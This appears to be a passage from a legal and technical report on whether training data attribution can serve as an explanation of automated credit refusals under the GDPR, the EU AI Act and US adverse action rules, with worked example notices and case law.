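Example-based explanations can be possible even if the training data are private, because someone other than the applicant can often see the records. Su and colleagues write that such explanations are not possible in this case, which is too strong.

A data protection authority has the clearest right to a full attribution. The GDPR lets it demand any personal data and other information it needs for its work, from the controller or from companies that process data on the controller's behalf. Its staff are bound to professional secrecy. The power to demand data from other companies helps when a vendor holds the training records and the bank has never seen them. A court can also receive the full attribution when it has to balance the applicant's rights against those of the borrowers. The bank can normally give an outside auditor access under a contract that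 limits what the auditor does with the data.

The refused applicant will usually receive a summary like the card about the 420 loans, provided that no group or value band is narrow enough to reveal an individual. Naming the borrowers, or showing their records with the names removed, would need a separate legal basis under the GDPR, and curiosity about the model is unlikely to provide one. The applicant's case for seeing a particular record is strongest when an authority or court finds that the challenge can't succeed without it, for example because the parties dispute whether that loan defaulted. Even then, the applicant may need only the disputed entry and the evidence for it, without the borrower's name or the rest of the file.

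## Answering a request for explanation under the GDPR

A bank must answer an applicant's request for an explanation even if it can't show them its list of past loans. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask whether a controller has made an automated decision about them. If it has, the controller must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The GDPR doesn't define "logic", so the case for attribution depends largely on how courts have read that word.

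### Which decisions count

Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions described in Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. If a loan officer genuinely considers the file and is free to disagree with the score, the decision normally falls outside Article 22.

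Article 22(2) allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on one of these exceptions still has to explain the decision.

Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency. For years, a lender could send a refused applicant to the agency, and the agency could reply that it had only supplied a number. Beata Hubrig, in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), calls this organised irresponsibility. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with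 the person.

The ruling makes attribution more practical in one respect, because it requires the agency that calculates a decisive score to explain it. Unlike a bank that uses a vendor's model, the agency usually holds the data behind the score.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what an explanation must contain on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the case about the €10-a-month phone contract. The Court first compared the language versions of the GDPR. Where the English version has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese have a word for "useful", the Romanian has "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish have words closer to "important". The German and English words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court treated all these meanings as complementary.

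The Court read "logic" just as broadly. The Czech version uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish version a word for "principles", and the Court adopted both. It concluded that the article covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles by which a machine uses personal data to reach a specific result.

The Court then considered the purpose of the information. The general right of access lets people check that their data are correct and that the controller is using them lawfully. With an automated decision, the main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it reached. Scholars had long disputed whether the GDPR contains such a right, as Loredan recounts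 in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*.

An explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the controller from this duty. The person has to be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it isn't legally binding.

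For profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, the Court said that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court did not require this kind of explanation, but its suggestion is the most specific guidance in the judgment.

The Court also said that the agency has to explain the difference if the good credit standing it had reported really differed from the profile behind the refusal. The separate right to check whether one's own data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from point (h).

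### What SCHUFA has to explain

Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026 (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter listing the data it held and the scores it had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months, with the probability that the person would pay and a risk rating for each type of data. These types included general data (such as date of birth), past payment defaults, credit applications in the last year, the amount of credit in use and the length of credit history. As Schebitz notes in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026), the claimants were not satisfied with the letters and wanted to understand the method behind the ratings.

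SCHUFA won all four appeals. The court set aside the parts of the Dresden Higher Regional Court's judgments that had gone against SCHUFA, and sent the cases back for a new hearing. But the written reasons, described in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the outcome. Where a score was decisive for whether a business accepted someone as a customer, SCHUFA must disclose the rating it gave to every type of data and the relative weight of each rating. It can't refuse simply by calling its method a business secret.

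Dresden now has to examine whether each score had this decisive effect. The claimants must reword two of their demands, which the Federal Court of Justice considered imprecise. The court also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers SCHUFA's "base score", because SCHUFA computes it only for consumers themselves.

People who can't see how a bank made its decision will find it hard to prove that a score was decisive. According to Hubrig, the court made this easier by allowing courts to presume that the score was the reason if the refusal came shortly after SCHUFA sent it. The court also named six higher regional courts, which hear appeals, that had demanded too much proof from consumers. The ruling partly answers Janal's complaint, made three weeks earlier in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026), that most German civil courts had carried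 on as usual despite the EU judgments. Hubrig still objects that people can't find out how SCHUFA weighs their data until they have been refused a loan or a flat because of a score.

In a judgment of 11 June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, also required a concrete decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating in 2019. The lower court held that the credit agency owed him an explanation because a poor rating could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. The agency objected that it shouldn't owe one just because it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The higher court agreed and overturned the judgment, because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a specific decision about the man, or what effect it had on him.

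If the duty concerns one past decision, an attribution has to describe the model that made that decision. An agency that has since retrained its model can't run the attribution on the new version, so it would need to have kept the old model, its training file and preferably the random seed. An attribution averaged over many training runs would not describe the procedure "actually applied".

### Germany's new scoring rule

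Germany has since written its own list of what scorers must disclose. Section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. Under the text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), anyone who produces such a score must provide the following on request:

- the personal data about the person and the criteria used for the score
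- the weighting of the categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria that affect the score most
- how informative the particular score is
- the scores produced and who received them

The scorer must keep this information for a year. Section 37a BDSG creates a further exception to the ban in Article 22(1). Germany's data protection authorities stated in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that the section applies directly only to automated decisions.

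No item on the list requires training records. Attribution could still help with the third item, because a score's reliability depends partly on the data behind it. A bank could tell an applicant that few past borrowers had a similar profile, or that the score varied by four points when the bank retrained the model ten times. It is unclear whether a court would expect that much.

### Whether a list of past loans meets the standard

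None of these courts was asked about attribution, so we can only infer whether Article 15(1)(h) covers it. The argument that it does starts from the phrase "all relevant information". If a bank's model learned from past loans and some of those loans raised an applicant's score, their influence seems to be part of how the bank reached the result. The Court of Justice also said that the logic can concern the use of "personal data and other data", which could include data about other people's loans.

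But the wording narrows as the judgment goes on. The final ruling, which national courts must follow, requires the controller to explain the procedure applied in using "the personal data concerning that person". The bank trained its model on other people's data before it received the application, then applied the finished model to the applicant. In the same way, a tax office that explains an assessment has to show how it applied the tax rates, but doesn't have to explain how parliament arrived at them.

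This objection is weaker for models that use past records every time they make a prediction. If a bank decides by a vote among the 25 most similar borrowers, comparing the applicant with those borrowers is part of the procedure, so an honest explanation would have to mention the vote. It wouldn't have to include the 25 records, because the applicant can understand how the vote works, and which of their own data determined the 25 borrowers, without seeing anyone's file. A tabular foundation model that takes past loans as context is similar, although how it uses those loans is much harder to describe.

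Relevance also depends on the purpose of the explanation. When the purpose is to contest a refusal, a past loan is relevant if something is wrong with it, and most past loans have no such problem.

Past loans could count as the "real, tangible examples" called for in the EU guidelines that the Court cited, but this is weak support for using them to explain the logic involved in a decision. The Court mentioned such examples when discussing the significance and consequences of the processing, which are separate from the logic. It added that the Vienna court hadn't asked about significance and consequences.

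The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, adopted the guidelines in 2017 and revised them in 2018. The guidelines recommend giving examples of a decision's possible effects, and describe a car insurer that sets premiums by monitoring how customers drive. The insurer explains that dangerous driving may raise the premium, and offers an app that compares fictional drivers, one of whom accelerates fast and brakes late. These drivers are illustrations and were never in any training data. A bank could follow the same advice by inventing two applicants and showing what would happen to each.

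A better argument starts from SCHUFA's own method. According to Rijo, the judgments describe SCHUFA as matching a person's data against statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past. The regional court in Bayreuth described the base score similarly (LG Bayreuth, 2025). A score of 90% means that the person belongs to a group that together meets 90% of its payment obligations. The score's meaning therefore depends partly on other people, and an explanation that left them out would be misleading.

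SCHUFA should not necessarily list the past borrowers who most influenced an applicant's score. Suppose a much simplified scorecard puts the applicant in a group of 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 100 defaulted, and reports the group's default rate of 10%. Removing any one defaulter would lower the rate to 99/999, or about 9.91%, and removing any other borrower would raise it to 100/999, or about 10.01%. All 100 defaulters have the same influence, so there is no "top ten" to show. SCHUFA could give the whole attribution by saying that 100 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, which is shorter and easier to understand than a list and doesn't expose anyone.

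The applicant can't learn from that statement why the bank placed them in this group and not in a better one. That depended on the applicant's own data, such as two years in the current job and a high credit card balance. The main weakness of attribution under Article 15(1)(h) is that a list of other people's loans doesn't show applicants which of their own data the bank used, how it weighed them, or what difference other data would have made. The card about the 420 loans comes closer because it shows the applicant's figures beside those of two groups, but it doesn't show how much each figure counted either.

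A training data attribution is unlikely to satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by itself, even if it is accurate. A table of 100,000 influence values is no more intelligible than a formula, and a bank that lists only ten of the loans has to explain why those ten are enough.

### When training data may belong in the answer

The position changes if the applicant's own record is in the training data, for example because they repaid a loan from the same bank five years ago. As long as the bank can link the old record to the applicant, it is their personal data, so they can ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected. Nobody else's privacy is at stake. A bank that reports which of the applicant's data it used should arguably mention that it also trained the model on the old loan.

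That training record will usually have a tiny effect, perhaps a hundredth of a percentage point. The same loan could matter much more as a fact in the new application, for example if the bank wrongly recorded a late payment and the model counted it against the applicant directly. The applicant should therefore ask about both uses, and a bank that corrects the application file should check whether the mistake is still in the training file.

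Training data can also matter when the same person gets two different results. Suppose the bank approves an application in January but refuses an identical one in March, and the only change is that it retrained its model in February with loans from a new data supplier. A list of facts about the applicant can't explain the refusal, because those facts were the same in January. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court required an explanation of the difference between two results for the same person, and similar reasoning might apply here.

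The bank could answer that its updated model gives more weight to short employment. This answer concerns the procedure applied to the applicant's data, and it would probably be enough for the applicant. But the bank may need attribution to find out why the weight increased. The new supplier might, for instance, have marked closed accounts as defaults. If the applicant then disputes the change, the attribution could become important evidence.

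### The UK's approach to training data

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has given more explicit attention to training data. Its guidance *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute and published in 2020, separates six types of explanation:

| Type | What the organisation explains |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language |
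| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review |
| Data | Which data it used for the decision and how, and which data it used to train and test the model |
| Fairness | How it tries to keep decisions unbiased |
| Safety and performance | How it tries to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust |
| Impact | How it considers and monitors the effects on people and society |

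The data explanation is the best place for information about past borrowers, though it mostly covers where the training data came from and whether they were good enough, not which records affected a particular score. A bank could provide it in a paragraph stating which years its loan records came from, who supplied them and how it checked the recorded outcomes. Attribution could help the bank decide what to include. If it showed that one supplier's records had an unusually large effect on a refusal, it would make sense to name that supplier.

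The guidance is good practice and not a statutory code. UK law also now differs from the EU text, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. The new rules allow more kinds of automated decision, but organisations must still tell people about significant ones and let people contest them. UK courts may take EU judgments from 2025 into account but aren't bound by them.

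### Proposed changes to Article 22

The EU may loosen Article 22 too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package aims to cut compliance costs for businesses, as Rijo explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's draft would turn Article 22 into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

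The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they then had to enter three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission. The current Article 22 applies until those institutions agree on a text and adopt it.

If the Commission's version became law, lenders could automate more decisions without asking for consent. They might then owe more explanations, but the change would not by itself extend the meaning of "logic" to include training records.

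### A reply to the refused applicant

For the applicant with the 62% risk score, a reply based on these rulings could look like this, with invented figures:

> A computer program refused your loan application without a human decision. It estimated a 62% risk that you would not repay, based on your income, other debts, credit card balance, savings and time in your current job. We refuse loans when the estimate is above 50%. Compared with our average applicant, your two years in your current job raised the estimate by 14 percentage points, your credit card balance of €6,000 raised it by 9, and your income lowered it by 6. The other facts made little difference. With five years in your job and everything else the same, the estimate would have been 48% and we would have approved the loan. The program learned how to weigh these facts from the records of 100,000 past borrowers. You can ask a member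 of staff to review the decision, tell us why you disagree with it, and contest it.

The reply identifies the applicant's data, explains their weights as Germany's Federal Court of Justice expects SCHUFA to, and describes a change that would have led to a different result. Only one sentence mentions the training data, and the bank doesn't need attribution to write it. If the applicant asks how the program came to treat two years in a job as such a large risk, the bank will need to look at the past loans, and attribution is one way to find the ones that mattered.

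## Answering a request for explanation under the EU AI Act

When a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant usually has no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, but Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of these decisions. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, the explanation must cover the AI system's role in reaching the decision and the main elements of that decision.

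### Who can ask, and about which decisions

The decision must have legal effects on the person, or affect them to a similar degree in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant whose loan the bank approves therefore can't normally use Article 86. Past borrowers whose records influenced a refusal can't either, because the refusal wasn't a decision about them.

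The deployer has to answer the request. If a bank buys a scoring model and uses it on applicants, the bank is the deployer. A credit agency that calculates scores with its own AI system probably owes the explanation itself, according to *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), the Research Institute's manual for companies that accompanies the report by Hospes and colleagues.

Article 86 applies to the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The annex includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, university admissions, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, and doesn't profile people. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion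 for the Austrian government, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that a bank can't avoid explaining a decision by saying it used a high-risk system only for such a task.

The boundary between simple algorithms and AI systems is also unclear. A scorecard based on logistic regression, the kind of model for which attribution works best, could be one of the harder cases to classify.

The article applies only if the bank decided "on the basis of" the system's output. Recital 171 narrows this to decisions based mainly on the output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner favour a wider reading that covers any use that could substantially affect the result. Otherwise, they argue, the article would add little to the GDPR. On their reading, it could cover a loan refusal by an officer who considered the score along with other information.

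Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it is unsettled how far the GDPR displaces it. When in doubt, the Research Institute advises companies to assume that both rights apply and to address both in one letter.

### When the right starts

In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. It didn't postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the general date didn't change.

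The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not have effect yet, because it covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(2), which puts the Annex III systems in that category, is one of the postponed provisions. But Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and the annex already lists credit scoring, so the right may already apply to it.

The second argument is stronger. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed date of 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Every credit model now in use falls into this group. Read literally, this means that no bank owes an Article 86 explanation before 2 December 2027, and that the duty then covers only new or significantly redesigned models. Systems intended for public authorities must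 comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

However, the recital on this exemption is meant to let companies keep selling an existing design without new certification. It doesn't mention the rights of affected people, and the literal reading would leave Article 86 without effect for its first 16 months. The better view is that the article has formally applied since August 2026, but a bank with an existing model has a serious argument that it owes no explanation yet. A bank that retrains its model every month on new loans might even argue that the design is still the same, although new training data can easily turn an approval into a refusal.

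Many applicants won't know that they can ask. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them, but this duty has been postponed.

### The role of the AI system

Hospes and colleagues explain what a company should say about the system's role: at what stage it used the system and for what purpose, how much of the decision the system determined, and whether staff could depart from the output and did so in this case. For the applicant with the 62% risk score, a bank could write something like this:

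> Our program estimated the risk before a loan officer looked at your application. Officers can approve a loan when the estimate is above 50% if they record a reason, and they did so in 8% of such cases last year. The officer who read your application found no reason to depart from the estimate.

A list of influential records doesn't provide any of this, because the system's role depends on how the bank used the score. Two banks could use the same model and get the same list of influential loans for the same applicant, even if one refuses everyone who scores above 50% and the other gives the score little weight.

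### The main elements of the decision

The European Parliament's draft of this article required an explanation of the "main parameters" of the decision and the "related input data". The final version refers instead to the "main elements" of the decision and doesn't mention input data. Hospes and colleagues argue that applicants must still learn which data the bank used, because recital 171 says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

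Hospes and colleagues also think the bank should explain how much each factor counted, since this can reveal discrimination. The law scholar Philipp Hacker doesn't think the article generally requires this, except where a factor's influence is itself a main element of the decision. Stanciu (2025), in slides for a German conference, sides more with Hospes and colleagues, saying that companies will usually have to give the facts, criteria and weights behind the AI output, especially if the output was important to the decision.

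The change from "parameters" to "elements" is the best textual argument for including training records, because a past loan could be an element of the decision even though it isn't a parameter. Hospes and colleagues read "elements" as going beyond technical details. But the loan officer who made the decision never saw the past loans, so it is hard to call them elements of that decision.

The drafting history also counts against attribution. The Act defines training data and input data separately, and even the more demanding draft mentioned only input data. Lawmakers deleted that reference to the applicant's own data, so they are unlikely to have meant explanations to include the training records of 100,000 other people.

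The argument for including past loans is stronger in two situations. The first is when the bank uses a tabular foundation model, which receives past loans along with each new application, so those loans fit the Act's definition of input data. The second is when the bank already knows that a batch of false defaults turned an approval into a refusal. An explanation that mentions only the applicant's short employment would then be misleading. But Article 86 doesn't clearly require the bank to look for such a batch.

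Even then, the bank shouldn't send the list. The Research Institute's manual allows other people's personal data in an explanation only as aggregates or statistics. The card about the 420 loans would meet this condition and could accompany an explanation of the applicant's own data.

The Act sets no deadline for the reply. Hospes and colleagues recommend the GDPR's limit of one month, which is long enough to run retraining tests on a small model. They also suggest a more thorough explanation when the decision could do more harm, so an applicant refused a mortgage could expect more detail than one refused a phone contract.

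### How one study scored explanation methods

In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure how well ten common explanation methods suit the AI Act. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Three concern faithfulness to the model, and the others are stability, resistance to manipulation, brevity and level of detail. The researchers used ChatGPT to draft the ratings, then revised all of them.

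A legal expert on the team worked out which criteria each article requires. Article 86, for example, requires a brief explanation, while the technical documentation must be detailed. The researchers gave optional and partial requirements less weight and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

| Provision | Highest overall scores |
|---|---|
| Article 86 (explanation to the affected person) | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
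| Articles 13 and 14 (information for deployers, human oversight) | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV (technical documentation) | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 |

SHAP shows how much each fact about the applicant moved the prediction. Anchors and RuleSHAP produce if-then rules, and PDP plots how the average prediction changes with one feature. DiCE, a counterfactual method, ties with RuleSHAP for Article 86 if one applies the study's formula to its published ratings.

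None of the ten methods explains a decision by showing training records. The study also didn't score Article 10, the article most concerned with training data.

Attribution could do well or badly on these criteria. A list of single loans that influenced a neural network would lose points because it is incomplete and changes between training runs. A summary of two large groups of loans that influenced a logistic regression might get 4 out of 5 on every criterion, which would give it 0.80 for Article 86, the same as SHAP. The summary still wouldn't tell applicants which of their own circumstances mattered. The criteria assess the quality of an explanation but not whether it explains the right thing. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

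### Duties towards deployers and authorities

Chapter III requires providers to give information to people who can do more with it than an applicant can. None of its articles requires attribution, but attribution could help satisfy several of them. The examples below are invented.

Article 10, on data governance, requires providers to check their training data for errors, gaps and biases. Suppose several banks tell a vendor that its model has started refusing nurses it would have approved a year ago. The vendor adds up the influence of each data supplier's training records on 300 of these refusals. One new supplier provided 4% of the records but accounts for 40% of the upward influence on the risk scores. Staff check 200 of its records by hand and find 50 closed accounts wrongly marked as defaults. The vendor then corrects the data and retrains the model to see whether the refusals stop.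 Retraining is necessary because the separate influences of records don't always add up to their joint effect.

If the vendor suspects that some records raise the scores of an ethnic minority, it needs data on ethnicity to test this. The new Article 4a allows it to use such data when other data wouldn't be enough and the use is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The vendor may not give anyone else access to the sensitive data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. So it could tell a bank that it had removed a biased batch, but couldn't pass on the ethnicity data it used to find the bias.

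The technical documentation required by Article 11 and Annex IV lets authorities check whether a system complies. It includes where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. Because it describes the whole system and is written before the system goes on sale, an attribution for one applicant does not belong in it. The provider could instead retrain the model without each data source in turn and report how many decisions change. If removing a source with 5% of the loans changes 10% of all decisions, an authority would know to examine that source first.

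**Information for deployers (Article 13).** The instructions for use must explain the system's limits and how to interpret its output. Attribution might show that scores for self-employed applicants under 25 depend mostly on 150 loans from one region. The provider could then warn banks in other regions to check these scores by hand, without disclosing anything about the 150 borrowers.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output and override it. Training data attribution could show a loan officer that most of the loans behind a 62% risk score went to restaurant owners during the 2020 lockdowns. If the applicant is a nurse with a permanent contract, the officer has a reason to question the score. In the think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, examples made people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI system,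 but the study didn't test attribution. An officer might also reject a sound score just because the past borrowers look different from the applicant.

Official guidance is more likely to clarify these four duties than to clarify Article 86. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, and calls for standards from the European standards bodies on sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Neither the guidelines nor the standards are specifically required to cover Article 86, so the courts will probably have to decide what "main elements" means.

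### When the provider holds the training data

A bank that buys its credit-scoring model from a provider has to answer requests under Article 86 but usually doesn't have the loan records the model was trained on. Article 13 entitles the bank to instructions for use but not to the training records, and it doesn't take effect for credit scoring until December 2027. The Parliament's draft linked the right to an explanation to Article 13, but the final text removed the link. Stanciu asks whether the Act should have mentioned Article 86 in the provider's duties.

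Under the amended Article 25, a bank that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider must normally help by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and allowing technical access for testing. A bank that uses the system as sold can't rely on this rule.

Feature-based and counterfactual explanations largely avoid the problem because the bank can compute them without access to the vendor's training records. It submits altered versions of the application to the model and sees how the score changes.

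If the bank also wants attributions, it should require them in its contract with the vendor. The vendor would have to keep every version of the model with its training file and random seed, and return a summary of the influential groups of loans quickly enough for the bank to reply within a month. The bank can't get the same result by searching its own files for similar borrowers, because the vendor's model may not have been trained on those loans. Such a search would produce a similar-case explanation, and the bank would have to describe it as one.

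Authorities have better access. Article 74 entitles the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act to see a provider's training data when their work requires it. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body can ask these authorities for a system's documentation, and the authorities must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. If an equality body receives dozens of complaints about credit refusals based on one model, a market surveillance authority could test whether the refusals depend on the same batch of training records, even if none of the banks that use the model could.

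## Giving reasons for refusing credit

US law is more specific than the GDPR or the AI Act about what a lender must tell a refused applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons, and Regulation B sets out how. The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a duty for lenders that use credit reports. None of these rules mentions training data attribution, but they describe a reason precisely enough to judge whether a list of past loans from the training data could count as one.

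### What a US lender has to send

A lender has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision once it has all the information it normally considers. If it refuses credit, its adverse action notice must either state the specific reasons or offer them on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, publishes sample letters for both options. In the CFPB's *Sample Form C-5* (2022), which offers the reasons on request, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

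Under the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The commentary doesn't fix the number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But it can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the connection to repaying a loan is unclear.

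The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 150:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall |
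|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 20 | 48 | 28 | 32 | 12 |
| Credit card balance | 25 | 43 | 18 | 40 | 15 |
| Savings | 30 | 34 | 4 | 32 | 2 |
| Income | 60 | 54 | −6 | 50 | −10 |
| Total | 135 | 179 | | 154 | |

Time in the job ranks highest in the first comparison, and the credit card balance ranks highest in the second. Regulation B allows creditors to use either comparison, or any other method whose results are substantially similar to one of them. Creditors may therefore use methods that disagree to some extent, as long as each one measures the applicant's own points.

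If a loan officer is also involved, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the officer refuses an applicant who passed the scoring stage, the applicant must get the officer's reasons. If the applicant's score was borderline, the reasons must come from both stages. The officer's reasons must relate to factors "in the applicant's record", so an officer who looked at an attribution and refused the loan because of what happened to past borrowers would still need to find a reason in the applicant's own file.

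The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when the lender relied even partly on information from outside its own files and the application, such as a credit report. The lender must disclose that it did so, along with any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries was a key factor. The Act defines key factors by their effect on the applicant's own score, so the disclosure again concerns facts about the applicant.

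The key factors behind a credit score don't replace the reasons for the refusal. Suppose a credit agency's score was low because of a high card balance, but the lender gave that score little weight and refused the loan because of the applicant's short time in the job. In the notice, the lender has to give the card balance as a key factor behind the score and the short time in the job as the reason for the refusal.

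### Withdrawn guidance and a new rule

The CFPB used to have guidance on complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders can't use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific reasons for refusing credit. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) warned lenders that use AI not to tick a reason on the sample checklist if it isn't the real one.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of others. The agency's acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the agency should not rely on the documents during its review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

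The withdrawal changes less than it seems to for adverse action notices, because the circulars interpreted Regulation B and its commentary, which still require accurate reasons and make no exception for complicated models. The checklist in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes "temporary or irregular employment". A lender that ticks this box for an applicant with a permanent job, because it is the nearest match for "two years in the job", has still given an inaccurate reason.

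The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The amendments concern discrimination and do not change the section on adverse action notices, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

### Two notices for the same refusal

Suppose the lender with three past loans is American and counts in dollars. Its model uses one fact, the number of loans the applicant already has, and it refused an applicant with two. A notice that names the principal reason could be very short:

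> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reason is the number of loans you already have.

A real letter also needs the lender's name and address and a standard paragraph about discrimination. Otherwise, this notice meets the requirements, because it names a specific fact about the applicant and the only factor that the model scored. The applicant would have got the loan with one existing loan instead of two, but Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say so.

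The second notice uses the attribution:

> We cannot approve your loan application. We predicted that we would lose about $2,140 on your loan, and our limit is $1,500. We made this prediction using the records of three past borrowers. The borrower whose record affected it most had three loans, and we lost $4,000 on that borrower. Without that record, we would have predicted a loss of $1,200 and approved your loan. The records of the other two borrowers lowered our prediction.

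Every sentence in this letter is true, and an auditor would learn far more from it than from the first. It still fails Regulation B, because the predicted loss is a failing score, which isn't a sufficient reason, and the rest describes other people. An attentive reader might guess that the number of loans mattered, but the notice doesn't give it as the reason, and if the model used 20 facts, the reader would have little chance of guessing correctly.

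The commentary makes it hard to accept the argument that the lender "considered" the past borrowers because its model learned from them. Both of the commentary's methods for choosing reasons use the points an applicant earned for each factor, and applicants earn no points for other people's loans. The argument is stronger for a nearest-neighbour model, but the lender would still have to explain which of the applicant's circumstances led the model to those borrowers.

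A lender might shorten the second notice to "you resemble borrowers who defaulted". That isn't specific either, because a lender could say it to almost everyone such a model refuses. The standard text of the CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022) includes a similar statement, that the scoring system's values come from "analyses of repayment histories of large numbers of customers". But the form has a separate space for the reasons for denial, which would be unnecessary if a general reference to past customers were a reason.

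The short version can also be false. In this example, the borrower most like the applicant lowered the prediction, and the borrower who caused the refusal had more loans.

### Turning influential loans into reasons

The best reply in defence of attribution is that the lender doesn't have to send the list, and could instead give as reasons the facts that the influential borrowers share with the applicant. On the card for the applicant with the 62% risk score, the 420 loans that raised the score most went to people with a similarly short time in the job and a similar credit card balance. A notice citing "length of employment" and "credit card balance" would be specific and would describe the applicant, and Regulation B doesn't require any one method of finding reasons.

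This conversion can add information when facts matter in combination. For example, a short time in the job might count heavily only for people who also have high card balances. A method that examines one factor at a time can miss this, but a group of influential loans that nearly all have both features would suggest it. The lender can also use the conversion to identify which past loans gave the factor its weight and have staff check them.

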